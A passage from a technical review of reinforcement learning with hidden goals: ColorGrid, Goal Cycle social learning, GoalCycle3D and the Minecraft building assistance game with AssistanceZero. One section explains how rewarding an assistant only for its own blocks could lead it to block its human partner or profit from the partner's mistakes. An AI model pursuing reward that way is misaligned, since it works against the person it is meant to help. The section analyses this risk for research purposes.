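The researchers added a fixed penalty whenever the two agents came within 10 steps of each other, to keep the faster one from taking everything. They tested this in runs where only the leader knew the goal. The follower explored while wrong blocks carried no penalty, but it again stopped collecting blocks once the penalty for wrong ones began to rise. Annealing therefore failed in these runs, which are the most direct evidence on whether it works with a hidden goal.

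The rewards in the penalty-free phase may explain why. A follower that takes every block earns about 21 points in 128 steps. One that takes only blocks of the colour it believes to be right earns about 37 points multiplied by its accuracy, so its guesses must be right about 57% of the time for this to earn more. An informed agent can reach that accuracy by learning to use three inputs, but the uninformed follower first has to learn to infer the right colour from the blocks the leader picks. Less accurate guesses could still help it choose between two equally distant blocks, but the gain is small. The follower probably still takes nearly every block at step 7 million, and from then on it learns that taking blocks is bad.

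On this view, annealing gives the follower more time to learn but does not make it use that time to learn about colour. The goal-prediction task could do that, since it trains the follower's memory directly, but *ColorGrid* does not repeat the four-way comparison with the goal hidden.

### Rewards for being in the right place

The distance penalty is a form of reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide learning. Some runs used a penalty of 0.25 or 0.5. At 0.25 per step, an agent loses almost 0.9 points in the three and a half steps it typically takes to reach a goal block, which nearly cancels the reward for taking it. Goal blocks between the two agents become hardly worth collecting.

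Extra rewards can therefore change which behaviour is best. One form avoids this. It pays the agent

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is a fixed function that rates how promising each state is and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole path, the discounted payments cancel except for the first and last, so an agent can't profit from lingering near something or walking in circles. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that this form leaves the Nash equilibria of a game with several players unchanged, and that any other form may change them. A constant charge for being near a partner does not have this form.

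The second shaping reward in ColorGrid is modeled on an electric field. Each goal block gives off a positive value and each wrong block a negative one, and both grow stronger as an agent approaches. Collecting a goal block still gives about ten times as much reward as the field does. Even with these more frequent rewards, the follower still failed in the setting where collecting a random block loses points on average.

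One would expect this if both kinds of block have fields of equal strength. A follower that doesn't know the goal approaches wrong blocks twice as often as right ones, so approaching blocks loses points on average, just as taking them does. With denser rewards, the follower would then only learn sooner to stay away. The field may therefore have added to the exploration penalty that the researchers blame.

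### Starting from agents that knew the goal

Warm starting, which means beginning training from a network that has already learned a related task, is the only change that the researchers reported as helping when the goal was hidden. They first trained a leader and a follower for 80 million steps with the goal visible to both and a prediction weight of 0.2. They then used these agents to start training a follower that couldn't see the goal, and kept the distance penalty for part of the run. The penalty for wrong blocks rose between 10 and 20 million steps in one configuration and between 4 and 10 million in another. The agents scored better than with a newly initialised follower, and all the configurations gave similar results.

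A warm-started follower can already walk to blocks of one colour and avoid the others when it is given the colour. Its goal input now contains only zeros, so it still has to infer the colour from the leader. The network described in the paper has a recurrent memory layer only when the goal is hidden, so the follower's memory layer started untrained unless the informed agents also had one.

The result is promising, but the evidence is weak. A new follower that collapses adds nothing to the score, so even a small contribution would be an improvement, and the researchers did not report how large the improvement was. The score also covers both agents, so it would rise if the leader collected more or the follower got in its way less often, even if the follower never inferred the goal. Comparing the colours that the follower takes with the current goal would show whether it did.

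### How often the goal changes

Rewards hardly differed between a fixed goal and one that changed with a probability of up to 75% per step. The researchers reasonably conclude that ColorGrid is hard for reasons other than the changing goal, but the result doesn't show that a changing goal is harmless. At 75%, the right colour has usually changed before an agent can walk three or four steps to a block, so even a perfectly informed agent would earn much less than with a fixed goal. The similar scores therefore mean that the agents failed to exploit the fixed goal. Because they failed at every setting, the experiment can't measure how much harder a changing goal makes the task.

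The researchers also speculate that the follower might learn roughly when the goal is about to change. It can't, because the chance of a change is the same at every step, however long ago the last one was. The follower can learn only how common changes are.

### One set of PPO settings

The researchers ran many different experiments rather than a few with many seeds. They leave more seeds and a search for better PPO settings to future work. The large effect of annealing is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is at least 33 points with or without the prediction task and fits the arithmetic of the penalties. The results they describe without figures are much less certain.

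ColorGrid used a clipping range of 0.2 and split each batch of 2,048 steps into four, whereas Yu and colleagues recommend a smaller range and undivided batches. At 5% density, an untrained agent would find only about four right blocks and eight wrong ones in each quarter of a batch. The recommendations come from MAPPO runs, so they may not carry over to independent PPO. ColorGrid's other settings were cautious, with only four passes over each batch and a low target for how far the policy should move in one update. Still, the paper's conclusion that independent PPO can't solve the game has been shown for only one configuration.

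### The missing MAPPO run

The researchers left out MAPPO on the grounds that the leader and the follower can't share networks and that each agent's reward should depend on its own actions. Neither reason rules out MAPPO, because each agent can have its own critic, and an agent's reward can be chosen separately from what its critic sees. MAPPO also wouldn't have needed any new information, since the goal-prediction task already uses the true goal during training.

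However, a critic for the follower could misestimate returns if it used only the global state, which is how *TANDEM* (2026) describes MAPPO's critic. Suppose the goal is red and the follower is near a red block. A follower that has worked out the goal will probably take the block, while one that hasn't may walk past it. A critic given the grid and the goal but not the follower's memory assigns both the same value, so it undervalues moving towards the block for the first follower and overvalues it for the second.

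*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) recounts earlier proofs that critics of this kind give biased gradients, and that a critic which also receives the agent's history does not. According to *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), the policy's memory is enough to avoid the bias. In ColorGrid, the critic could receive the grid, the goal colour and the contents of the follower's recurrent layer. It wouldn't need the full state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradients stay unbiased with any extra signal that depends on the state.

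The gain from correcting the bias may be small. In the pursuit-evasion experiments, the critic with access to the policy's memory did only slightly better than the state-only critic in an arena with walls. ColorGrid's advantage estimates also rely mostly on actual rewards, with $\lambda$ at 0.95, which limits the effect of a biased critic. Since no critic can make blind picks worthwhile, MAPPO would be most likely to help if combined with annealing or a warm start, while the follower is still taking enough blocks to learn from.

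## Goal Cycle: learning a hidden order by watching an expert

ColorGrid's goal-prediction task needs the right answer as a label at every training step. An extra task that uses only the agent's own observations has also helped independent PPO agents learn from others in Goal Cycle, a grid game that Ndousse, Eck and colleagues introduced in *Learning Social Learning* (2020). Plain PPO agents that trained beside skilled players still ended up stopping after a single point.

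### The game

An agent moves around a 13 by 13 grid with obstacles and, in the main version, three goal tiles. The tiles look identical, and the game places them at random in every episode. The agent earns 1 point for the first tile it reaches, whichever it is. After that, it earns 1 point for each tile it visits in the correct cyclic order, which the game never displays, and loses 1.5 points for each tile it visits out of order. An episode lasts about 250 steps, so an agent that knows the order can complete the cycle many times.

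The agent sees a 7 by 7 patch of the grid, including itself, as a small colour image. Each agent's colour shifts from red towards blue as it collects points and goes back to red after a penalty, so the agent can tell from its own colour whether the last tile was right. Ndousse and colleagues added these colours as a cue to which agents are worth copying, since people and animals tend to learn from individuals who seem successful.

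Two experts share the grid with the learner. Each agent earns points only for its own tiles, so the learner gains nothing when an expert scores. Agents can walk through each other, so they can't block one another. Goal Cycle therefore tests whether an agent can infer something from another's behaviour, without the complications of a shared reward.

Unlike ColorGrid's leader, the experts don't know the hidden information when the episode starts. They are better than the learner only at finding the order by trial and then exploiting it. Once an expert has found the order, a learner can infer it from the expert's route. In the main runs, the experts apparently kept training at a tenth of the learner's learning rate, so they were nearly frozen partners.

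### The price of a second tile

Three tiles have only two possible cyclic orders. After the first tile, one of the other two is right and one is wrong, so a blind step to a second tile earns on average

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1.5 = -0.25.$$

A blind guess is right half the time, which is below the break-even accuracy of 60%. But the agent can learn the order from a single try. If the second tile is right, it should keep going in the same direction; otherwise it should reverse. The table gives the average return for four strategies, assuming that after a mistake the cycle continues from the tile the agent is on.

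| What the agent does after its first tile | One more tile | Two more tiles | Ten more tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps visiting tiles blindly | 0.75 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Tries one tile, then uses what it learned | 0.75 | 1.75 | 9.75 |
| Follows an expert that has found the order | 2 | 3 | 11 |

Exploring greatly raises the score of an agent that can use what it finds out, and lowers the score of one that can't. An untrained network can't, because it would have to remember which tile it came from, notice its own colour on arrival and connect the two. Over ten further tiles, exploring beats stopping only once the agent's choices after the first try are right about 61% of the time. Until then, the agent learns from its rewards to stop, much as the ColorGrid follower learned to avoid blocks. The main difference is that the first tile in Goal Cycle always gives a reward, so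 an agent that learns to stop there still scores 1.

### Can PPO learn from a demonstration that earns it nothing?

Ndousse and colleagues give a general argument for why agents that learn only from rewards make poor use of experts. Their example is a room with a locked door rather than Goal Cycle. An agent gets a reward only if it picks up a key, opens the door and reaches a goal on the other side, which a novice is very unlikely to do by chance. An expert then opens the door in full view of the novice. The simplest policy gradient, which has no critic, changes the novice's network in the direction

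$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the novice's own reward from step $t$ onwards. If the novice doesn't reach the goal in that episode, every $R_t$ is zero, and so is the whole sum. The demonstration leaves the network exactly as it was. Q-learning soon has the same problem. After many unrewarded episodes, all its estimates have shrunk to zero, and the network can output zero for an open door without representing the door at all.

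PPO multiplies by the advantage instead of the reward, so an episode without reward can still change the policy. Suppose the novice has reached the goal a few times before, so its critic predicts a return of 0.3 throughout the episode. If no reward arrives, the advantages are about −0.3 (taking $\lambda = 1$ for simplicity), and PPO makes the novice's actions less likely. The critic's error also changes the policy, because in this network the two share most of their layers. But the update would have had much the same direction if the expert had stood still, because it reflects only that the novice earned less than expected. PPO learns from a demonstration only to the extent that the expert's actions help to predict the novice's own rewards. If the novice has never earned any, the critic settles at zero and the original argument applies to PPO too.

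The argument fits Goal Cycle less well, because almost every episode brings a reward for the first tile. A novice that still wanders onto further tiles also tends to gain points when it happens to go where an expert has just gone, and plain PPO could in principle learn from this. The loss of a quarter of a point per blind step more likely explains why the novice stops.

Once the novice has stopped, however, the zero-gradient argument does apply to the rest of the episode. The novice earns no reward after its first tile and the critic correctly predicts none, so every later advantage is close to zero. The experts can circle the tiles in the novice's view for 200 steps without changing its policy. The entropy bonus, with a weight of only 0.00001, does almost nothing to get it moving again. In this game, the penalty therefore explains the collapse, and the zero-gradient argument explains why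 the novice doesn't recover from it.

### Predicting the next image

The remedy gives the network something to learn at every step, whether or not a reward arrives. Ndousse and colleagues attach an extra branch to the layers that the policy and the critic share, which include a recurrent memory layer. The branch receives the output of these layers and the agent's current action, and it predicts the next image, $\hat{s}_{t+1}$. Training then adds to the PPO loss the term

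$$\frac{3}{T}\sum_t \big|\,s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1}\,\big|,$$

which is the average error of the prediction over $T$ steps, with a weight of 3. When an expert is in view, the next image depends on where the expert steps. To predict it well, the shared layers have to encode where the expert is and something about where it is going. The label is simply the next observation.

A second version of the branch reconstructs the current image instead of predicting the next one. Its network has to keep track of the experts' positions and colours, but it doesn't have to learn how they move.

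### Results by seed

The researchers trained five seeds of each kind of learner with the full penalty of 1.5.

| Learner | Experts present | Extra task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | No | Predict the next image | All five seeds stopped after one tile, for a return of 1 |
| Plain PPO | Yes | None | All five seeds stopped after one tile, for a return of 1 |
| Reconstructing | Yes | Reconstruct the current image | Better than plain PPO, worse than predicting |
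| Predicting | Yes | Predict the next image | Four of five seeds beat the experts |

Neither the prediction task nor the presence of experts solves the game alone, since the solo learners and plain PPO both failed. Five seeds is a small number, and if the prediction task made no difference, the four successes among the ten runs with experts would still all fall in the same group about 5% of the time. But all ten solo and plain PPO runs ended at the same return, which makes an accident less likely.

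The paper is inconsistent about which extra task produced the agents that beat their experts. In the 2020 version, the text and the caption to the learning curves both name prediction. In the 2021 conference version, the text names prediction but a caption names reconstruction. The caption is probably wrong, because that version's appendix also uses the reconstruction label for agents whose next-image prediction error it plots.

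A learner can outscore its expert teachers in this game without being better at finding the order. An expert has to discover the order for itself, and its second tile earns −0.25 on average. A learner that waits for the expert to find the order and then follows the expert gets 1 point for the same tile, an advantage of 1.25 per episode, though it loses some of that by waiting.

The reconstructing learners improved even though reconstruction doesn't teach a network how anything moves. Part of the benefit must therefore come from representing the other agents at all, which plain PPO has little reason to do once the rewards stop.

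### Why the penalty both hinders and helps

When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty, their predicting agents no longer learned from the experts. Without the penalty, guessing the second tile earns half a point on average, so the agents found the order by trial and error and ended up with much the same solitary strategy as the experts. When moved to a game with four tiles, they did about as well as those experts, but agents that had learned to follow did far better.

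The penalty therefore has two opposite effects. It makes information from a partner more valuable, since following an expert to the second tile is worth 1.25 points more than guessing, compared with 0.5 without a penalty. It also punishes the exploration that could teach a plain PPO agent that following works. An extra task that doesn't depend on rewards lets the agent get past this punishment and benefit from the expert's information.

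The experts were trained with a different solution, a penalty curriculum. In one example, an agent trained for 81,920 episodes with a penalty of 0.5 and then continued with a penalty of 1. A blind step earns an average of 0.25 in the first stage and 0 in the second. Blind steps lose points on average only when the penalty exceeds 1, so the agent can learn to use its own colour as feedback before that happens. The experts also trained with the prediction task.

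A similar schedule failed in ColorGrid when the goal was hidden from the follower. One likely reason is that the ColorGrid follower has to learn the goal by watching the leader, while a Goal Cycle agent can discover the order from its own successes and mistakes, so the easy phase contains everything it needs to learn.

Agents learned less from weaker experts. Those trained with imperfect experts still outperformed solo learners, but only one seed in five beat its experts. Imperfect experts should be easier to beat, so this suggests that the learners' success depended heavily on the quality of the behavior they watched.

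### New maps, and episodes without experts

An agent that has learned to follow experts should be able to follow different experts in a new game. To test this, the researchers put agents trained on three tiles into two new games without further training.

The four-tile version has six possible orders, and a blind guess at the second tile is right only a third of the time, for an average reward of −0.67. The experts from the three-tile game did very badly in this version, repeatedly visiting tiles out of order. A rule such as "if the first direction is wrong, go the other way" works with three tiles but fails with four. The agents that had learned to watch others followed a new set of experts and kept scoring well.

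The other game, Four Rooms, uses a larger 17 by 17 grid with walls and a single goal in one of sixteen corners. The reward falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the episode. The three-tile experts did moderately well, and the agents that had learned from them did better by following an expert at Four Rooms. The 2021 version adds a maze in which two agents that move at random accompany the experts. The learners still beat the baselines there, so they weren't just following whoever was nearby.

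These transfer scores average the best three of five seeds, so they show what the method can achieve when training goes well and overstate what to expect from a single run.

Learning to follow an expert can make an agent worse at playing alone. The researchers tracked one predicting seed throughout training, and at first it could solve the three-tile game alone. After about 500,000 episodes it came to depend on the experts, and its performance without them fell. When no expert was present, it didn't explore, which is sensible given the penalty but doesn't help if the expert never returns.

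Changing the mix of training episodes fixed this. From about episode 500,000, a copy of the same agent played 75% of its episodes alone and 25% with experts. It could still solve three tiles alone while it learned to follow experts on four. Agents that had only trained alone had all stopped at one tile. The evidence comes from a single seed, but the difference is large. Watching experts had taught the agent a skill it could not find by itself under the full penalty, and the solo episodes preserved that skill.

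### Agents that needed no extra task

Other studies contradict the idea that an extra prediction task is necessary. In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) placed a learner and a scripted teacher in a pair of rooms with eight corners, one of which held the goal. The teacher knew which corner it was and went straight there. The learner trained with A3C, an actor-critic method related to PPO, and nothing in its training encouraged it to attend to the teacher. Even when the goal was hidden from the learner, it learned to reach the goal in fewer steps with the teacher present than without.

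That task was easier to learn from. The learner saw the whole map from above, with the teacher's position in a separate input channel, so it didn't have to learn to recognise the teacher. Going to a wrong corner apparently only delayed it. The teacher's first moves also revealed information the learner couldn't otherwise get. Ndousse and colleagues point out that the learners in that study gained from the teacher only when it visibly used information they lacked, whereas the experts in Goal Cycle start out not knowing the order, like every other agent.

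PPO can also learn from an expert without the extra loss. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) adapted Goal Cycle into a game called Goal Sequence, in which agents visit goals of three types in a hidden, non-repeating order on a 7 by 7 grid. The agents used PPO and a network with memory. During training, an agent shared its grid with an oracle that could see the full state. Each episode had several trials on the same sequence. The oracle was always visible in the first trial, and its chance of being visible fell steadily to zero by the last, so the agent had to remember what it had seen.

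Once trained, the agents could learn from each other. An agent watched the best agent of the previous generation, improved on what it saw, and then served as the example for the next generation. Over ten seeds, this did significantly better than training a single agent for the same total time.

Agents learned best from an imperfect oracle. Cook and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the information the oracle received. In a simpler task of guessing a hidden sequence of digits, agents did worse with very accurate oracles because they relied on copying and didn't learn to explore. They also did worse with very random oracles, which gave them little worth copying. In Goal Sequence, agents needed more accurate oracles, though still imperfect ones, probably because finding and following another agent on a grid is harder to learn.

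Three differences could explain why these agents needed no extra loss. Their oracle had access to the correct order, their grid was smaller, and their input included the reward from each step, so feedback didn't depend on reading a colour from an image. Cook and colleagues changed all three together, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

Adding a prediction task doesn't guarantee success either. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* trained new independent PPO agents beside experts in a Minecraft-like survival game with 22 possible achievements per episode. The experts averaged 15.84 achievements. New agents that couldn't see the experts reached 15.44, while those that could see them reached 14.44 without a prediction task and 15.44 with one. All of these differences are within the margins of error.

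The researchers think the agents failed to learn because they weren't close enough to each other. A bonus for staying close brought them together but lowered their scores, because they explored less and gathered fewer resources. A simpler explanation is that an agent that couldn't see the experts already scored within half an achievement of them, so watching could add almost nothing. The game has no hidden information that only an expert knows, and trying things out does less harm than stepping on a wrong tile in Goal Cycle.

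Watching a partner may help only when it reveals something the learner can't easily find out by itself, which would explain these results. In Borsa and colleagues' rooms and in Goal Sequence, the partner had information the learner lacked. In Goal Cycle, the penalty made it harder for the learner to find the order by itself. Neither was true in the survival game.

### The same problem in three dimensions

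Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, built GoalCycle3D, a three-dimensional version with hills and obstacles, and with coloured spheres instead of tiles. They trained their agents with maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), a different actor-critic algorithm from PPO, so their results apply to independent PPO only indirectly. The expert was a scripted bot that followed the correct order.

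An agent earns 1 point for its first sphere and for each later one in the right order, and loses 1 for a wrong one. Either direction around the cycle counts as right. With five spheres, a random guess at the second is right half the time and earns 0 on average. A guess at the third is right for only one of the three unvisited spheres, so it averages −0.33. Agents that trained without an expert learned to avoid spheres and scored 0. They gave up even the guaranteed first point, perhaps because they never learned to treat the first sphere differently from later ones.

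To measure how much an agent learns from an expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues compare its scores in three situations: with the expert present throughout ($A_{\text{full}}$), present for the first half of the episode ($A_{\text{half}}$) and absent ($A_{\text{solo}}$). With $E$ as the expert's own score, their measure of cultural transmission is

$$\frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}.$$

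An agent that scores nothing alone gets $(1 + \frac{1}{2})/2 = 0.75$ if it follows the expert perfectly but forgets everything when the expert leaves, and 1 if it remembers the route and carries on. An agent that does equally well without an expert gets 0, so a low value can mean that the agent learned nothing or that it no longer needs help. The agents in the survival game got −0.056 without the prediction task and −0.010 with it, and their high solo scores suggest that they no longer needed help.

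During one successful agent's training on four spheres, the measure rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow the expert and approached 1 as it learned to remember. The measure then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to test possible orders by itself. Agents that trained without an expert never learned to do this.

The researchers then removed one ingredient at a time, with ten seeds for each variant:

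| Ingredient removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Expert (and the two ingredients below that depend on it) | Score of 0, with the agent avoiding spheres |
| Memory layer | Score of 0 |
| Attention loss, an extra task of predicting the expert's relative position | Score of 0, with the agent treating the expert as background |
| Expert dropout, which makes the expert disappear and return at random | The agent followed the expert but couldn't continue without it |
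| Automatic adjustment of task difficulty | Much lower scores in complex worlds |

The attention loss plays the same role as image prediction in Goal Cycle, but it needs the expert's true position as a label during training. It trains agents to predict only where the expert is now, and without it they learned nothing. This result and the partial success of the reconstructing agents in Goal Cycle suggest that much of what a plain learner lacks is a reason to notice its partner.

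In Goal Cycle, expert dropout serves the same purpose as solo episodes, but within a single episode. The agent sees the expert for a while, then gets more reward if it remembers the order after the expert disappears. Agents trained this way could repeat a demonstration for several thousand steps after the expert left, although their training episodes lasted only 1,800 steps.

The last component varies the terrain, the obstacles and the game itself. It widens the range of tasks when the agent is learning well from the expert and narrows it when the agent isn't. In complex worlds, this worked much better than training on the hardest settings from the start or sampling evenly from the whole range.

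Bhoopchand and colleagues also tested whether the agent was really copying. Each cycle has two correct directions, so they had the expert demonstrate one or the other. In 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed went in the demonstrated direction. The agent also copied an expert that demonstrated a wrong order, and kept following that order after the expert had gone, despite the penalties. It had trained only with near-perfect experts, so it had never needed to learn when not to copy. Training with imperfect oracles, as Cook and colleagues did, is one way to teach this.

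The method relies on conditions that other tasks may not meet. A first reward has to be easy to find, all the goals have to be visible, and the correct order has to stay the same throughout the episode. ColorGrid does not meet the last condition, so a follower there must also notice when a demonstration is out of date.

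## Minecraft building: helping a partner whose plan is unknown

The hidden goal is one of three colours in ColorGrid and one of two orders in the main version of Goal Cycle. Laidlaw and colleagues designed a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, in which an assistant helps a partner build a house without seeing the plan. PPO barely learned to help, even though the partner's policy was frozen. AssistanceZero, an algorithm that learns to predict the plan and searches for moves that fit its predictions, built about a quarter of each house.

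### The building game

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game is a fast simulation of the video game Minecraft, where players build with cubic blocks. Its world has 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each of which is empty or holds one of nine types of block. A human and an assistant share this world. At each step, a player can move one cell, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 possible actions across all cells and block types, but few are available at any moment because players can only reach nearby cells. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps.

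At the start of each episode, the game picks a house at random from a collection that people built for an earlier study. The human can see the finished design but the assistant can't, and they can't send each other messages. In the hidden-goal formalism, $\theta$ is the whole house, and it stays fixed for the episode. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

The assistant sees the current blocks, both players' positions and which player last changed each cell. A half-built wall stays visible as evidence of the plan, whereas in ColorGrid a block disappears once the leader takes it. Some help also requires little knowledge of the plan. Almost every house needs a foundation, for example, while the final decorations depend on the design.

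The reward is the drop in edit distance,

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta),$$

where $d(s, \theta)$ is the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current world $s$ into the goal $\theta$, and $s'$ is the world after both players have acted. A correct placement or removal earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, whoever makes it. A block of the wrong type in a cell that should hold a block earns 0, because the cell was wrong before and still is. With equal stakes for right and wrong, the break-even accuracy is 50%, as in the ColorGrid setting where the follower of a frozen leader learned to avoid all blocks.

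### PPO with the plan and without it

PPO builds well when it can see the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a PPO agent to build alone from a visible design, and it completed 79% of a house within three minutes of play and 96% within five. Human subjects completed 42% in five minutes. So the large world and thousands of actions aren't enough by themselves to make PPO fail.

The hidden-goal test paired the assistant with a frozen model of a human builder. The model had learned by imitation from 18 recorded episodes in which five people built houses. The table gives averages over 1,000 test episodes, with houses the assistants had not seen in training. Each PPO row after the first keeps the changes from the rows above it.

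| Assistant | House completed by the pair | Building actions by the human model | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with recurrent memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Reward for the assistant's own actions only | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Extra loss for placing the right type of block | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
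| AssistanceZero, no search at test time | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Recurrent PPO was no help at all. The best PPO assistant saved the human model 9 actions out of 200, and AssistanceZero saved 42.

The steady improvement down the PPO rows is less reliable than it looks. Laidlaw and colleagues also report a larger comparison of 21 PPO configurations, in which the one that appears to match the 3.5% row built 0.0% of the house. Only two of the 21 built more than 1%. Several had negative scores, meaning the assistant moved the building further from the plan, and the worst scored −14.4%.

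The control agent, which could see the plan, is also an imperfect comparison. It worked alone, so all its reward came from its own blocks, and it trained for 32 million steps, while the PPO assistants at their final settings trained for about 5 million. Testing an assistant that sees the plan and works beside the same human model would show more precisely how much of the failure comes from hiding the plan.

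### Why PPO stopped building

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute part of the failure to noise in the shared reward. The human model takes about 200 building actions in an episode of up to 1,500 steps, and with their discount factor of 0.95, rewards more than about 20 steps away count for little. The return after any assistant move therefore includes rewards from two or three of the human's building actions, some right and some wrong, while the assistant's own block is worth a single point.

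They also argue that the clearest signal early in training is that building loses points. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose half of the cells within reach should hold a block, which is probably an overestimate. In 18 tries, an untrained assistant that places random block types in random cells will on average gain a point once, earn nothing eight times and lose a point nine times. That averages −0.44 points per block, worse than the −0.33 for a blind pick in ColorGrid. The PPO assistant learned to build almost nothing.

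The paper's main hypothesis is still that PPO struggles because it has to learn to predict the plan and act on its predictions at the same time. The experiments test some explanations more thoroughly than others. Freezing the human model rules out non-stationarity from a learning partner, and the goal doesn't change within an episode. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions removes the noise that the human's blocks add to the reward. This made little or no difference alone, but it mattered more when combined with the extra loss for placing the right type of block. In the larger comparison, the assistant without memory built 7.2% of the goal with its own reward and 0.3% with the shared one. So the noise does some harm, but removing it helps much only if the assistant has another source of information about which blocks are right.

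Nobody tested the early-punishment explanation directly, for example by starting with no penalty for wrong blocks. The block-placing loss is the closest thing to a test. Whenever the assistant places a block in a cell that should hold one, this loss compares the block's type with the type in the plan, so the assistant learns something even from a block that earns 0. The weight of this loss falls to zero over the first 2 million steps. The assistant did a lot of random exploration during that stage, because the entropy bonus started with a weight of 3, compared with 0.01 in ColorGrid, and fell to 0.01 over the same period.

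Laidlaw and colleagues added an extra loss to the best PPO configuration to train it directly to predict the plan, using the same kind of prediction that AssistanceZero makes. The assistant's share fell from 7.2% to 2.8%, which suggests that predicting the plan was not PPO's only problem. Even if the extra loss made the predictions accurate, PPO would still have had to learn by trial and error that acting on them increases reward.

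PPO did slightly better without memory, which surprised the researchers, but AssistanceZero built 25.2% of the house with memory and −0.6% without it. This suggests that the history contains useful information that the current state of the building doesn't show, and that PPO failed to use it.

### The danger of rewarding only the assistant's own blocks

Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions makes learning easier, but it changes what the assistant learns to do. Suppose two blocks are missing and the assistant can reach both. If each player places one now, the shared reward is 2, and the assistant's own block earns 1 of it. If the assistant instead stands in the human's way and places both blocks itself, one now and one a step later, the shared reward falls to 1.95 after discounting, but the assistant's own reward rises from 1 to 1.95.

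Mistakes have a similar effect. When the human places a wrong block and the assistant removes it, the shared rewards cancel out. But an assistant rewarded only for its own actions gains a point, so it benefits from human mistakes that it can fix.

Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that training with this reward no longer solves the assistance game, and warn that it could encourage the assistant to keep the human from acting. Their PPO assistants built too little for this to show, but a stronger learner with the same reward would be more worrying. The ColorGrid researchers also wanted each agent's reward to depend on its own actions, which raises the same problem if agents can get in each other's way.

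### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. Before each move, AlphaZero simulates many possible continuations, using a neural network to guide the simulations towards promising moves and evaluate the positions they reach. This planning method, called Monte Carlo tree search, requires knowing the result and reward of each move. In the building game, both depend on the hidden plan, which determines which blocks are right and influences what the human does next.

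AssistanceZero therefore trains a recurrent network to predict what is missing. The network reads the history $h$ of states and actions and has four outputs, called heads:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head predicts the return from this point on.
- The goal head gives, for every cell, the probability that the finished house has each type of block there, or none.
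- The human-action head predicts the human's next action.

During training, the assistant runs 100 simulations before each move. Each simulation has four steps.

1. Choose an assistant action $a$. The search picks the one with the highest value of

$$Q(h, a) + \pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a)},$$

where $Q$ is the average return that earlier simulations found for the action, $\pi$ is the policy head's probability and $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action. The second term favours actions that the policy head rates highly and the search has rarely tried.

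2. Draw a human action from the human-action head's prediction, and use the rules of the game to find the resulting state.

3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the plans that the goal head considers possible. Listing $10^{400}$ plans is impossible, but it isn't necessary, because the reward for changing a cell depends only on what the plan has in that cell.

4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a history that the search has not visited before. The network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update $Q$ for every action along the path.

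The assistant then chooses its real move at random, strongly favouring the actions that the search tried most often.

The third step calculates much of what PPO has to learn by trial and error. Suppose the goal head gives a cell a 70% chance of being stone, 20% wood and 10% empty. A correct block scores 1, a block of the wrong type scores 0, and a block in a cell that should be empty scores −1. Placing stone there therefore scores $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$ on average, while wood scores only 0.1. If the chances are 30% stone, 10% wood and 60% empty, stone scores −0.3 on average, and the search will normally leave the cell alone until the human's actions give better evidence. AssistanceZero can calculate when to wait from its predictions, so it doesn't have to lose points to learn this.

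The third step further reduces noise in the estimated reward for the assistant's block. A simulated human action is evidence about the plan, so the search updates its prediction of the goal before estimating the reward for the human's block. For the assistant's own block, it uses the prediction from before the human's action. Either prediction would give the same reward for the assistant's block on average, because the assistant chose its action without knowing the plan. The earlier prediction is less noisy because it doesn't depend on which human action the simulation drew.

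After collecting experience, AssistanceZero trains all four heads. Leaving out the averaging over steps, the loss is

$$L = D\big(\pi^{\text{search}} \,\|\, \pi\big) + 0.01\,\big(V - G\big)^2 - 3\log \hat{p}(\theta \mid h) + \lambda\, D\big(\hat{p}(\theta \mid h) \,\|\, \hat{p}_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big) - \log \hat{p}(a^H \mid h).$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term trains the policy head to imitate the result of the search, and the second trains the value $V$ to match the actual discounted return $G$. The third trains the goal head to give the true plan a high probability, and the fourth trains the network to give a high probability to the action $a^H$ that the human took.

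The remaining term keeps the goal head from overfitting to recent houses by penalising predictions that differ from those it first made for the same history. Its weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 30 during training. Without this term, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25.2% to 18.1%, though each figure has a margin of error of about five points.

Only the value head learns from actual rewards, and its loss has a small weight. The goal head is trained on the correct answer for all 1,100 cells at every step, so it keeps learning even when the assistant builds nothing. ColorGrid's goal-prediction task works the same way, and both methods have the drawback of needing the true goal as a label during training.

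### What makes AssistanceZero better

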